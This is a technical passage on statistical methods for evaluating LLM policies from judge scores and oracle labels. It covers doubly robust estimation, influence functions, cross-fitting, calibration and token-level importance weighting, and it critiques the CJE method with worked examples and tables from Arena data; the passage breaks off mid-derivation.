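The estimator is exactly unbiased if $\hat m$ was not trained on the labels in the second sum. If it was, the residuals may not reflect the map's errors. In particular, an isotonic map preserves the mean of its training labels, so its residuals on those labels always average zero and the correction is zero. Landesberg therefore computes each residual with a map that was not trained on that response's label, but computes the predictions in the first sum with a map trained on all the labels. This leaves a small bias equal to the average difference between the two kinds of map.

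The correction is most useful when the map comes from another policy. For example, if an evaluator randomly labelled some of the unhelpful policy's responses in the Arena data, their residuals from the base policy's map would average about −0.31, and the augmented estimator would remove that bias. Landesberg prefers to withhold the estimate or fit a new map, arguing that such a correction fixes only the mean. But the policy value is itself a mean, so the objection is weak unless the evaluator also wants accurate predictions for subgroups or individual responses.

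The guarantee assumes that responses are labelled with the planned probabilities. If raters skip the responses they find confusing, this assumption fails, and the estimate's accuracy again depends on the quality of the map. Random labelling also does not correct errors in the oracle, because the estimator's target is the average oracle label.

### The influence function

Influence functions give a deeper justification for the estimator's formula than the bias calculation does. An *influence function* $\phi$ gives one observation's contribution to an estimator's error, and the total error is approximately the average of these contributions. For a simple average of labels, $\phi = Y - V$. By the central limit theorem, the standard error is the standard deviation of $\phi$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

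Kennedy (2022), in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, treats influence functions as derivatives. If a tiny share $\varepsilon$ of the population moves to a single value $y$, the population mean changes from $V$ to $(1-\varepsilon)V + \varepsilon y$. The derivative of the new mean with respect to $\varepsilon$ is $y - V$, which is the influence function of the mean.

When labels are missing, one can write the policy value as $V = \sum_z m(z)p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the share of responses with features $z$. Kennedy's shortcut is to apply the product rule from calculus. An extra response changes the shares $p(z)$, which contributes $m(Z) - V$. If it has a label, it also changes the average label of its group, which contributes $\frac{L}{e(Z)}(Y - m(Z))$. The sum is

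$$\phi = m(Z) - V + \frac{L}{e(Z)}\bigl(Y - m(Z)\bigr).$$

Setting the sample average of $\phi$ to zero and solving for $V$ gives the doubly robust estimator. The same steps give the estimator for logged responses.

In the example with short and long responses, if we use the true functions, an unlabelled long response has an influence of $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$. A long response with a label of 0.5 has an influence of $0.1 + (0.5 - 0.8)/0.2 = -1.4$. In a sample of 1,000, the labelled response lowers the estimate by 0.0014, while the unlabelled one raises it by only 0.0001. Most of the uncertainty comes from the few labelled responses.

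### The efficiency bound

The variance of this $\phi$, divided by $n$, is also the *efficiency bound*, the lowest variance that an estimator can generally achieve in large samples without further assumptions. The derivation uses easier problems, in which the evaluator knows everything about the population except one number. For each of these, a classical result called the Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely anyone can estimate the policy value. An evaluator who knows less cannot do better, so the bound for the hardest of these easier problems also applies to the original one. Kennedy shows that this bound is exactly the variance of $\phi$ divided by $n$.

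The bound applies to the worst-case error among populations close to the true one. It does not hold for every population individually, because an estimator that always returns 0.70 has no error when the true value is 0.70.

Assumptions can lower the bound if they rule out some of the nearby populations. Landesberg proves a general result of this kind and uses it to justify requiring the calibration map to be monotone. But under the theorem the bound can also stay the same, and with monotonicity it often does. If the true map is smooth and rises steadily everywhere, it still rises after any sufficiently small smooth change, so the assumption rules out no nearby populations. In that case, monotonicity helps by making the estimated map less noisy when labels are few.

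### How much the judge scores help

Under uniform random labelling, $e = n_L/n$. The two parts of $\phi$, $m(Z) - V$ and the weighted residual, are uncorrelated because the residuals average zero at every value of $Z$. Their variances therefore add. The variance of $m(Z) - V$ is $\mathrm{Var}(m(Z))$. The weighted residual is nonzero only for a share $e$ of responses, and squaring it introduces a factor of $1/e^2$, so its variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)]/e$. Dividing the total by $n$ gives

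$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m(Z))}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)]}{n_L}.$$

The approximation requires an estimated map that gets close enough to the ideal one as the sample grows.

The formula divides the variation that the judge can predict by the number of scored responses, and the variation it cannot predict by the much smaller number of labels. With labels alone, the variance would be $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n_L$, so the judge helps only to the extent that its scores predict the labels.

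The table below applies the formula to 5,000 responses with 250 random labels, again with Sood's standard deviation of 0.227 for the oracle labels. The last column shows how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Share of label variance the map explains | 95% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±0.028 | 250 |
| 15% | ±0.026 | 292 |
| 50% | ±0.020 | 476 |
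| 90% | ±0.011 | 1,724 |

The judge in the public Arena sample has a correlation of 0.39, which puts it in the 15% row, so it would help about as much as 42 extra labels. Scoring more responses with the judge, even an unlimited number, would narrow the interval by less than half a percent because nearly all the remaining variance comes from the labels.

A poor map makes the interval wider. For any fixed prediction $h(Z)$, the variance of the augmented estimator is

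$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n_L} - \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathrm{Var}\bigl(Y - h(Z)\bigr).$$

A constant error in $h$ does not affect this variance. One can therefore use the raw judge score as the prediction, which is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. With the Arena figures, the interval would be about ±0.027, nearly as narrow as with a calibrated map.

But if the judge's scores had the same spread and were unrelated to the labels, the interval would be ±0.032, wider than with no judge. Bang and Robins acknowledge that a very bad outcome model can reduce precision in this way, but they expect this to be rare in practice. Calibration largely prevents it here, because a map fitted to such scores would be nearly flat.

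*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* simulated a judge that gave ratings of 1, 2 or 3, and varied the average true outcome for the top rating from 3 to 9 across experiments. The corrected estimators all had roughly the right coverage, whether or not their maps from ratings to outcomes had the right shape. But as the relation between ratings and outcomes became less linear, nonlinear maps gave narrower intervals than linear ones.

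An evaluator can also reduce the variance by labelling a larger share of the responses whose labels are hard to predict. When labelling probabilities vary, the residuals contribute $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)/e(Z)]/n$ to the variance. Suppose short and long responses are equally common, and their labels have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively around the predictions. Labelling 7.5% of the short responses and 22.5% of the long ones takes as many labels as labelling 15% of each, but reduces this part of the variance by 20%. The estimate is still unbiased as long as the evaluator records the labelling probabilities and uses them in the weights.

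## Cross-fitting and root-n inference

The variance formulas for the doubly robust estimator treat the calibration map and the labelling probabilities as known. In practice the evaluator has to estimate at least the map, and errors in these estimates cause errors in the estimated policy value. *Root-n inference* uses a normal approximation whose standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. It is valid only if the resulting errors in the policy value shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

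### Three terms in the error

Let $\psi_i$ be what response $i$ contributes to the estimate when both nuisance functions are correct:

$$\psi_i = m(Z_i) + \frac{L_i}{e(Z_i)}\bigl(Y_i - m(Z_i)\bigr).$$

Let $\hat\psi_i$ be the same expression with the estimated functions, so that $\hat V$ is the average of the $\hat\psi_i$. Finally, let $B$ be the average of $\hat\psi - \psi$ over an unlimited supply of new responses, with the estimated functions held fixed. Then

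$$\hat V - V = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\psi_i - V)}_{\text{sampling}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat\psi_i - \psi_i - B\bigr)}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{B}_{\text{product}}.$$

The sampling term is an average of independent quantities with mean zero, so the central limit theorem applies to it, and the usual standard error is meant to measure its spread. The overfitting term is the difference between the effect of the nuisance errors on the sampled responses and on new responses. It can be large if the evaluator fits the map to the same labels used in the residuals. The product term $B$, the bias derived earlier for fixed functions, is the average of the map's error times the relative error of the labelling probability.

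The plug-in estimator's error contains the average of $\hat m - m$, with no second factor to make it smaller. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, explain why this is a problem for flexible methods such as random forests and neural networks. These methods smooth or shrink their predictions to limit noise, and the resulting bias typically falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the paper's simulation of a treatment-effect study, a plug-in estimator using a random forest was badly biased, while a corrected estimator was approximately unbiased on the same data.

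The correction helps because the remaining bias is a product of two errors, so small errors in the nuisance functions have no first-order effect on the estimate. Statisticians call this *Neyman orthogonality*. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) describes orthogonality and cross-fitting as the two essential components of double machine learning, the general method that Chernozhukov and colleagues proposed.

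### How cross-fitting controls overfitting

Suppose the evaluator fits the map on one half of the data and computes the contributions $\hat\psi_i$ on the other half. The fit used none of the second half's labels, so for those responses the map is a fixed function. The overfitting term then has mean zero, and its variance is at most the average of $(\hat\psi - \psi)^2$ divided by the number of responses. If the estimated functions approach the true ones, the term shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

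When the labelling probabilities are known, $\hat\psi - \psi = (\hat m - m)(1 - L/e)$. With 5,000 responses, a 5% labelling probability and a typical map error of 0.05, the overfitting term has a standard deviation of about 0.003. The sampling term has a standard deviation of about 0.013 with the Arena figures, so the map's error widens the interval by less than 3%.

Estimating from only half the data would waste the other half. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore swap the roles of the two halves and average the two estimates, a procedure they call *cross-fitting*. Averaging restores full efficiency because the estimates are approximately independent. With more than two folds, we can fit each map on more of the labels. For example, splitting 250 labels into five equal folds leaves 200 for fitting each map.

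For an LLM evaluation, the $K$-fold procedure is:

1. Assign every prompt to one of $K$ folds. Put all responses to that prompt in the same fold, whichever policy produced them and whether or not they have labels.
2. For each fold $k$, fit a map $\hat m^{(-k)}$ to the labels in the other $K-1$ folds. With CJE's two-stage map, this means refitting the splines, the ranks and the isotonic regression. If the labelling probabilities are unknown, estimate them from the other folds as well.
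3. Predict the label of every response in fold $k$ with $\hat m^{(-k)}$, including the responses that already have labels.
4. Compute $\hat\psi_i$ for each response, using its out-of-fold prediction both on its own and in the residual.
5. Average the $\hat\psi_i$ over all of the policy's responses. This is the estimate.
6. Divide the standard deviation of the $\hat\psi_i$ by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error. If the policy answered each prompt several times, average the contributions for each prompt first and let $n$ be the number of prompts.

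Step 1 matters when the evaluator pools labels from several policies. A hard prompt tends to lower the labels of every response to it, and similar policies may also get the same judge score, as the base and clone policies usually did in the public Arena sample. If the base response were in the training folds and the clone response in the held-out fold, the base label would pull the calibration map towards the clone label, so the map would not be independent of the clone label. Landesberg prevents this by hashing the prompt's identifier to assign folds, and uses the same folds for the calibration map and the importance weights.

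### What goes wrong without it

Without cross-fitting, an isotonic map's residuals average exactly zero, as noted earlier, and the augmented estimator collapses into the plug-in.

The table below shows this for the eight invented labels from the earlier isotonic example. The last column comes from two-fold cross-fitting, with alternate rows in each fold and linear interpolation between the fitted points.

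| Judge score | Oracle label | Residual, map fitted to all eight labels | Residual, map fitted to the other fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.200 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.050 | −0.133 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.133 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.200 |
| **Average** | 0.60 | 0 | −0.003 |
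| **Root mean square** | | 0.056 | 0.147 |

Cross-fitting changes the correction from zero to −0.003, which hardly affects the estimate, but it makes the residuals much larger. A standard error based on the in-sample residuals would understate the residuals' contribution by a factor of 2.6. Fitting each map to only four labels exaggerates the gap, but in-sample residuals are generally too small.

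More flexible maps make this worse. A map that reproduces every training label has in-sample residuals of zero. With 5,000 responses, 250 labels and predictions as spread out as the Arena labels, the usual formula would give an interval of about ±0.006, compared with ±0.028 from the labels alone.

A map that converges quickly can still overfit. Chernozhukov and colleagues constructed one whose error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even though it shifts each prediction slightly towards that observation's own outcome. Without sample splitting, the bias from this shift grows without limit relative to the standard error. Two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias in their simulation. They also give a less artificial example, in which a lasso regression selects $s$ relevant predictors from a long list. The theory requires $s^2$ to be much smaller than $n$ without splitting, but only requires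 $s$ to be much smaller than $n$ with it. At $n = 10{,}000$, splitting raises the limit on $s$ from well below 100 to well below 10,000.

Cross-fitting is not always necessary, however, because the overfitting term also vanishes if the map comes from a sufficiently simple class of functions, such as non-decreasing functions of a single score. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone, 2024) relies on this when it cross-fits the initial predictions but then runs one isotonic regression on all the labels. For CJE's score-only map, the collapse into the plug-in therefore does little harm to the estimate if the labelled slice is large, random and drawn from the same policy. This gives little assurance with 50 labels, or when a random forest replaces the splines in the two-stage map.

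### Which map goes in which term

Step 4 uses the same out-of-fold map for a response's prediction and its residual, as in standard double machine learning, whereas Landesberg uses out-of-fold maps only for the residuals.

| Method | Map for the predictions | Map for the residuals | Bias if the labelling probability is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJE | Fitted to all labels | Out-of-fold | Average difference between the two kinds of map |
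| Double machine learning | Out-of-fold | The same out-of-fold map | None |
| Cross-prediction | Average of all $K$ fold maps, on unlabelled responses | Out-of-fold | None |

In CJE's version, the map's error no longer cancels exactly. Suppose the full map is on average 0.008 too high on new responses and the out-of-fold maps are 0.010 too high. The correction then subtracts 0.010 when it should subtract 0.008, leaving a bias of −0.002. This is negligible next to a standard error of 0.013, and it should shrink as the labelled slice grows, because each out-of-fold map differs from the full map only in leaving out one fold's labels. But the usual proof for cross-fitting does not cover this bias.

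Landesberg uses the full map because it has lower variance. Cross-prediction, introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), gets a similar benefit without the mismatch. It fits $K$ maps as in cross-fitting, averages their predictions over the unlabelled responses, and subtracts the average out-of-fold error on the labelled ones. Each map is fitted without the unlabelled responses or its held-out labels, so its expected prediction is the same on both sets and its average error cancels. If the labels are a random sample, the estimate is exactly unbiased for any learning algorithm and any number of labels.

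Zrnic and Candès also prove a central limit theorem that does not require the map to be correct. The maps only have to be *stable*, which means that maps fitted to different samples approach a common average map $\bar m$, even if $\bar m$ is wrong. With a fixed number of folds, they can approach it at any rate. Leave-one-out fitting is riskier because the number of folds grows with the number of labels, so the maps have to stabilise faster. The variance in large samples is

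$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\bar m(Z))}{n - n_L} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - \bar m(Z))}{n_L}.$$

An evaluator could avoid these complications by fitting one map to half of the labels and computing residuals on the other half, but this wastes labels. Zrnic and Candès compared the approaches by estimating how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015, using satellite images and 319 to 957 trusted labels. Over 100 random splits of the data, cross-prediction gave narrower 90% intervals than either splitting the labels or ignoring the images, and its intervals varied less from one split to the next. Since an isotonic map takes almost no time to fit or apply, adopting cross-prediction or the standard form would add little computing time to CJE.

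### The product-rate condition

Cross-fitting does not remove the product term. If $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ denotes the root-mean-square size of an error over the population, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|B| \le \lVert \hat m - m\rVert \cdot \left\lVert 1 - \frac{e}{\hat e}\right\rVert.$$

For root-n inference, this product has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. It does if each factor shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because $n^{-1/4} \times n^{-1/4} = n^{-1/2}$. This requirement is fairly modest, since an error proportional to $n^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as much data to halve, whereas one proportional to $n^{-1/2}$ takes only four times as much.

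One function's error can also shrink slowly if the other's shrinks fast enough. For example, an isotonic map's error shrinks at about $n^{-1/3}$ if the true relation is monotone and the labelled share stays constant, so the error in the labelling probabilities only needs to shrink faster than $n^{-1/6}$.

For logged responses, importance weights replace the inverse labelling probabilities. Landesberg states the product condition correctly in the theorem for this case, but wrongly adds that it holds if, for example, either factor shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. The appendix repeats the example "with the other consistent", meaning that the other error may shrink to zero at any speed. If the map's error shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$ and the weights' error as $n^{-0.1}$, they meet these conditions, but their product shrinks only as $n^{-0.4}$. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ gives $n^{0.1}$, so the bound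 on the bias grows relative to the standard error.

The last two columns below give the bound on the bias as a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$. It has to approach zero.

| Map's error | Weights' error | At $n = 10{,}000$ | At $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^{-0.3}$ | $n^{-0.3}$ | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| $n^{-0.3}$ | $n^{-0.1}$ | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| $n^{-0.3}$ | Fixed at 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| $n^{-0.3}$ | 0 (known weights) | 0 | 0 |

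The actual bias may be smaller than the bound if the two errors are unrelated, but the stated rates do not guarantee that.

The mistake does not invalidate the theorem, because its proof uses the correct product condition. But an evaluator who relies on the example instead of the condition could wrongly conclude that a good calibration map makes up for bad weights.

The problem does not arise when CJE is used as recommended, with fresh responses and a random labelled slice, because the known labelling probability makes the second factor zero, so $B = 0$. As in cross-prediction, the interval is then valid as long as the map converges to some function, however slowly and even if that function is wrong.

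### A consistent estimate with a bad interval

If the evaluator has to estimate both functions, getting one of them right is enough for the estimate to converge to the truth, but generally not for the confidence interval to be valid. Suppose the map converges to the wrong function, while a flexible method estimates the labelling probabilities with an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$. The product of the two errors also shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, so the bias goes to zero. But the standard error shrinks faster, as $n^{-1/2}$, so the ratio of bias to standard error can grow as $n^{1/6}$, and coverage then gets worse as the sample gets larger.

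Simple parametric models are an exception. If a correctly specified logistic regression estimates the labelling probabilities, its error shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, and so does the product. The product then behaves like another sample average, and a suitable standard error can account for it. Bang and Robins used such models in their simulation, so the protection they found against a wrong model does not necessarily extend to intervals based on machine learning.

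Benkeser, Carone and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Doubly robust nonparametric inference on the average treatment effect* that with flexible methods, double robustness "does not readily extend to inference". According to the documentation of van der Laan's software package, *Causal Inference*, standard doubly robust estimators also mainly protect the estimate, not the confidence interval.

### Repairing the interval by calibration

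van der Laan and colleagues address this by adding a calibration step to ordinary cross-fitting. In the missing-label setting, their procedure is:

1. Compute out-of-fold predictions of the labels and of the labelling probabilities, with any learning method.
2. Run an isotonic regression of the labels on the predicted labels, pooling all folds.
3. Run another isotonic regression of the indicator $L$ on the predicted labelling probabilities.
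4. Use both calibrated predictions in the doubly robust formula.

To see why this helps, suppose the map is good and the weights are bad. The weights' error can be split into a part that depends only on the map's prediction and a remainder. After the isotonic regression, the average label in each group of responses with the same prediction exactly equals that prediction. The residuals in the sample are therefore uncorrelated with anything that depends only on the prediction, including the first part of the weights' error, even though that part is unknown. Its contribution to the estimate is then an ordinary sampling fluctuation, which a normal approximation can handle.

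Controlling the remainder requires an additional assumption that van der Laan and colleagues call *partial orthogonality*. Roughly, once the map's prediction is known, the ideal prediction must add little information about the weights' error. The remainder is then at most proportional to the square of the map's error. If the map's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the remainder shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, even if the weights converge arbitrarily slowly or to the wrong function. The same argument works with good weights and a bad map.

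One factor at this rate can therefore be enough, but only for a different estimator and under an extra assumption. Landesberg also applies isotonic regression to importance weights, but regresses the estimated weights on the judge scores. This smooths the weights but, unlike the regression of $L$ in step 3, does not check them against the data, so it does not provide the same guarantee. Some extra assumption is unavoidable because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, no method can meaningfully improve on the standard doubly robust estimator if one assumes nothing about the nuisance functions except how accurately they can be estimated.

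The usual standard error, computed with the calibrated functions, is valid if both functions converge to the truth, no matter how slowly one of them converges. If one converges to the wrong function, the standard error needs another term. Van der Laan and colleagues avoid estimating that term by using a bootstrap that refits only the isotonic regressions.

They tested the method on several semi-synthetic datasets, which combine real background variables with simulated outcomes, to estimate an average treatment effect. Both estimators used gradient-boosted trees. The table shows some of the results, with root-mean-square error relative to the average size of the effect.

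| Dataset | Coverage, standard | Coverage, calibrated | Error, standard | Error, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC-2017, setting 18 | 21% | 71% | 1.01 | 0.61 |
| ACIC-2017, setting 20 | 29% | 89% | 2.16 | 1.48 |
| Lalonde CPS | 14% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Lalonde PSID | 48% | 83% | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| IHDP | 58% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Twins | 96% | 96% | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Calibration often improved coverage a great deal, but coverage reached 95% only on the Twins data, where the standard estimator also reached it. On the two Lalonde datasets, calibration reduced bias but increased total error, so the calibrated estimates must have been noisier, possibly because only the standard estimator used a fixed rule to truncate extreme probabilities. These results support calibration as an improvement, but an evaluator should not count on it for the stated coverage in samples of a few thousand.

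Another theoretical weakness is that when one function converges to the wrong limit, the normal approximation holds for each fixed population, but not uniformly across similar ones. However large the sample, the approximation may still be inaccurate for some populations very close to the true one. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore still recommend estimating both functions as well as possible.

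They first posted the paper in November 2024 as *Automatic doubly robust inference for linear functionals via calibrated debiased machine learning*, and have since revised and retitled it. Van der Laan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Improved Debiased Machine Learning through Optimization and Calibration*, develops the same approach in its first part.

An evaluator with a random labelled slice does not need this repair. It is more relevant to voluntary ratings, where nobody knows the labelling probabilities, and to logged responses with estimated weights. Even there, it cannot make up for missing data. According to the documentation of *Causal Inference*, calibration can stabilise extreme weights but does not remove the need for overlap.

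## Evaluating a new model from another model's logged responses

An evaluator who cannot run a new policy has to estimate its value by reweighting the logging policy's responses. This can work well when a policy chooses among a few options, such as ten advertisements. Free text allows so many possible responses that the weights often become useless within a paragraph or two.

### Weights from token probabilities

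A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Let $a_t$ be the $t$-th token and $h_t$ the prompt plus all earlier tokens. For a new policy $\pi'$ and a logging policy $\pi_0$, the importance weight of a response with $T$ tokens is

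$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi'(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The evaluator computes it by *teacher forcing*, which means feeding the logged response to a model and recording the probability the model assigns to each token. Landesberg reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not support this for their chat models, and found only one host of open models, Fireworks AI, that supported it reliably. An evaluator with this access can usually generate fresh responses too, which removes the main reason for reweighting.

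Small differences between the two policies compound across tokens. If the new policy gives every token of a 200-token response 2% more probability than the logging policy does, the weight is $1.02^{200}$, or about 52. If it gives every token 2% less, the weight is about 0.018.

### Effective sample size

The basic weighted estimator is the average of $W_iY_i$ over the log. The *self-normalised* version divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, which is the same as rescaling the weights to average 1. The effective sample size (ESS) is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the weights average 1, this simplifies to

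$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(W)}.$$

Equal weights give an effective sample size of $n$, and it falls to nearly 1 if a single response has almost all the weight.

In a simple model, the effective share of the sample falls exponentially with response length. Suppose each of a response's $T$ tokens adds an independent amount with variance 0.03 to $\log W$, and the total is normal with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.03\,T$. True weights average 1, so $\log W$ must have mean $-\sigma^2/2$. Then $\mathbb{E}[W^2] = e^{\sigma^2}$, and the effective share of the sample is $e^{-\sigma^2} = e^{-0.03\,T}$.

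| Tokens | $\sigma^2$ | Effective share | Effective number out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 47% | 2,362 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 22% | 1,116 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.0% | 249 |
| 200 | 6 | 0.25% | 12 |
| 400 | 12 | 0.0006% | 0.03 |

A variance of 0.03 is modest. It means that the two policies' probabilities for a typical token differ by about 17%.

The last row describes a log that almost certainly lacks the responses with the largest weights. The effective sample size can't be used to detect this, because it is never below 1 when computed from actual data. The average raw weight is a better check, since it should be close to 1 and tends to fall far below 1 when important responses are missing. This check doesn't work after self-normalising, which rescales the weights to a fixed average.

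### Why stepwise correction does not help

In reinforcement learning, where a policy may collect rewards at many steps, researchers avoid some of this by correcting the prediction at every step. Jiang and Li (2016) did so in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. Let $\hat v(h)$ predict the remaining reward from state $h$, and $\hat q(h,a)$ the remaining reward after taking action $a$ there. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\rho_t$ is that step's probability ratio, the estimator works backwards from the end:

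$$D_t = \hat v(h_t) + \rho_t\bigl(r_t + D_{t+1} - \hat q(h_t,a_t)\bigr), \qquad D_{T+1} = 0.$$

The estimate is the average of $D_1$. Each reward is multiplied only by the ratios up to its own step, so a reward at the tenth step is multiplied by ten ratios even if the episode has 200 steps.

A judge or an expert usually scores only the finished response, so the only reward is $r_T = Y$, which must be weighted by the product of all the ratios. The intermediate corrections do not help, because they account for what the environment does between steps, and here the next state is just the old text plus the new token. If the predictions are consistent, so that $\hat q(h_t,a_t) = \hat v(h_{t+1})$, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\hat v(X) + W\bigl(Y - \hat q(X,A)\bigr)$, the doubly robust estimator for whole responses.

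*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) showed how to replace the product of ratios with a single ratio, which is how often the new policy reaches a given state and action divided by how often the logging policy does. This greatly reduces the variance when many histories lead to the same state, as in a board game where only the current position matters. But the state of a text is everything written so far, which can be reached in only one way, so the single ratio equals the original product unless some summary can replace the full text.

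### Smoothing the weights along the judge score

Landesberg uses the judge score as such a summary. If the score captures everything about a response that affects its expected label, only the average weight at each score matters. This average is

$$m^*(s) = \mathbb{E}[W \mid S = s] = \frac{p'(s)}{p_0(s)},$$

where $p'(s)$ and $p_0(s)$ are the shares of the new and logging policies' responses that score $s$. For example, if 66% of the new policy's responses would score 0.85, compared with 60% of the logged ones, the ideal weight at 0.85 is 1.1.

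Without fresh responses, the evaluator does not know $p'(s)$ and has to estimate the smoothed weights from the raw ones. CJE does this in three steps:

1. It rescales the raw weights to average 1 and fits two isotonic regressions of the weights on the judge score, one rising and one falling, with cross-fitting.
2. It mixes the two curves, and optionally a constant weight of 1, in the proportions that minimise the estimated variance of the weighted scores (or of the weighted residuals, for the doubly robust estimator).
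3. If the variance of the mixed weights is above 1, it shrinks them towards 1 until the variance equals 1.

Smoothing the weights can raise the effective sample size without adding any information. In an invented example with ten responses, five have a calibrated score of 0.5 and five have 0.8. One low-scoring response has a weight of 2, one high-scoring response has a weight of 8, and the other eight have weights of practically 0. The effective sample size is about 1.5, and the estimate is $(2\times0.5 + 8\times0.8)/10 = 0.74$. Averaging the weights within each score gives 0.4 and 1.6, which raises the effective sample size to 7.4. But the estimate is still 0.74 and still depends on the same two responses.

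Steps 2 and 3 change the estimate but don't necessarily improve it. Limiting the variance to 1 guarantees an effective share of at least 50%, so smoothed weights would always pass Landesberg's recommended minimum of 30%.

Step 2 considers only variance and does not penalise bias. If the new policy is better than the logging policy, the correct weights rise with the score. This increases the variance because the highest scores get the most weight, so minimising variance pushes the weights toward a constant. With constant weights, the estimate is the logging policy's own value. These objections to smoothing are inferences from the published procedure, and Landesberg does not raise them.

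### Results on the Arena prompts

On the Arena prompts, the log consisted of the base policy's 4,961 responses. The values in the last column below are also inferred, as explained after the table.

| New policy | Effective share, raw weights | Effective share, smoothed weights | Largest possible shift from the base policy's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.02 |
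| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.04 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.04 |

With the raw weights, the effective sample size for the last three policies was only 20 to 35 responses. Across all the policies, the weights ranged from about $10^{-130}$ to $10^{2}$.

The clone's result is more surprising. The clone uses the same model and system prompt as the base policy, so every weight should be exactly 1 and the effective share should be 100%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to the hosting service, which returned inconsistent log-probabilities, and to rounding errors in summing them. If the errors in $\log W$ were normally distributed, a share of 26% would imply a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a typical weight would be wrong by a factor of about three. Similar errors presumably affect the other policies' weights.

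Smoothing raised the effective shares to between 82% and 99%, but the policies still could not be ranked with the smoothed weights. In the next table, the weighted estimators use only the log, while the other two also use fresh responses from the new policy. The errors are for the score-only calibration map and again exclude the unhelpful policy.

| Estimator | Pairs in the right order, score-only map | Pairs in the right order, map with length | Root-mean-square error |
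|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted, raw weights | 38.3% | 37.4% | 0.160 |
| Weighted, smoothed weights | 47.1% | 46.5% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 79.1% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, smoothed weights | 90.9% | 94.1% | 0.023 |
| Plug-in on fresh responses | 91.8% | 94.4% | 0.023 |

Guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly. Raw weighting did worse, which suggests a systematic error. If its ordering of the six pairs without the unhelpful policy was random, it must have ranked the unhelpful policy above the other policy about 80% of the time in the remaining pairs.

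The weighted estimators' 95% intervals contained the true value 98–99% of the time, but only because they were wide, extending about 0.36 to either side of the estimate with raw weights and 0.19 with smoothed weights.

Landesberg also tried *stacking*, which combines several doubly robust estimators, weighted to minimise the estimated variance. It ordered 91.9% of pairs correctly with the score-only map and 92.1% with length added, so it did not meaningfully beat the plug-in either.

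### Accurate levels and random rankings

With smoothed weights, the weighted estimator's typical error was only 0.025, almost as low as the plug-in's, but its rankings were no better than chance. We would expect both results if every estimate were close to the base policy's value. The clone, premium and parallel-universe policies all have true values near the base policy's 0.75, so an estimator that returned 0.75 for each would have small errors but couldn't rank them.

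The effective sample sizes support this reading. When weights average 1, a weighted average of scores differs from the plain average by the covariance between weights and scores, whose magnitude cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The weights' standard deviation is $\sqrt{n/\mathrm{ESS} - 1}$, or 0.43 for the unhelpful policy. The calibrated scores' standard deviation is about 0.09, if the map explains as much of the label variance as Sood's correlation of 0.39 implies. The smoothed weights could therefore move the unhelpful policy's estimate by at most about 0.04, although its true value is roughly 0.27 below the base policy's.

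### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg instead argues that the rankings are poor because the logging policy rarely produces responses typical of the new policy. Let $G$ be a set of responses typical of the new policy, containing a share $\alpha$ of the new policy's responses and a share $\beta$ of the logged ones. A lower bound on the standard error of the weighted estimator follows in three steps.

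First, split the variance of $WY$ into the part that comes from noise in the label of a given response and the part that comes from differences between responses. Dropping the second part gives

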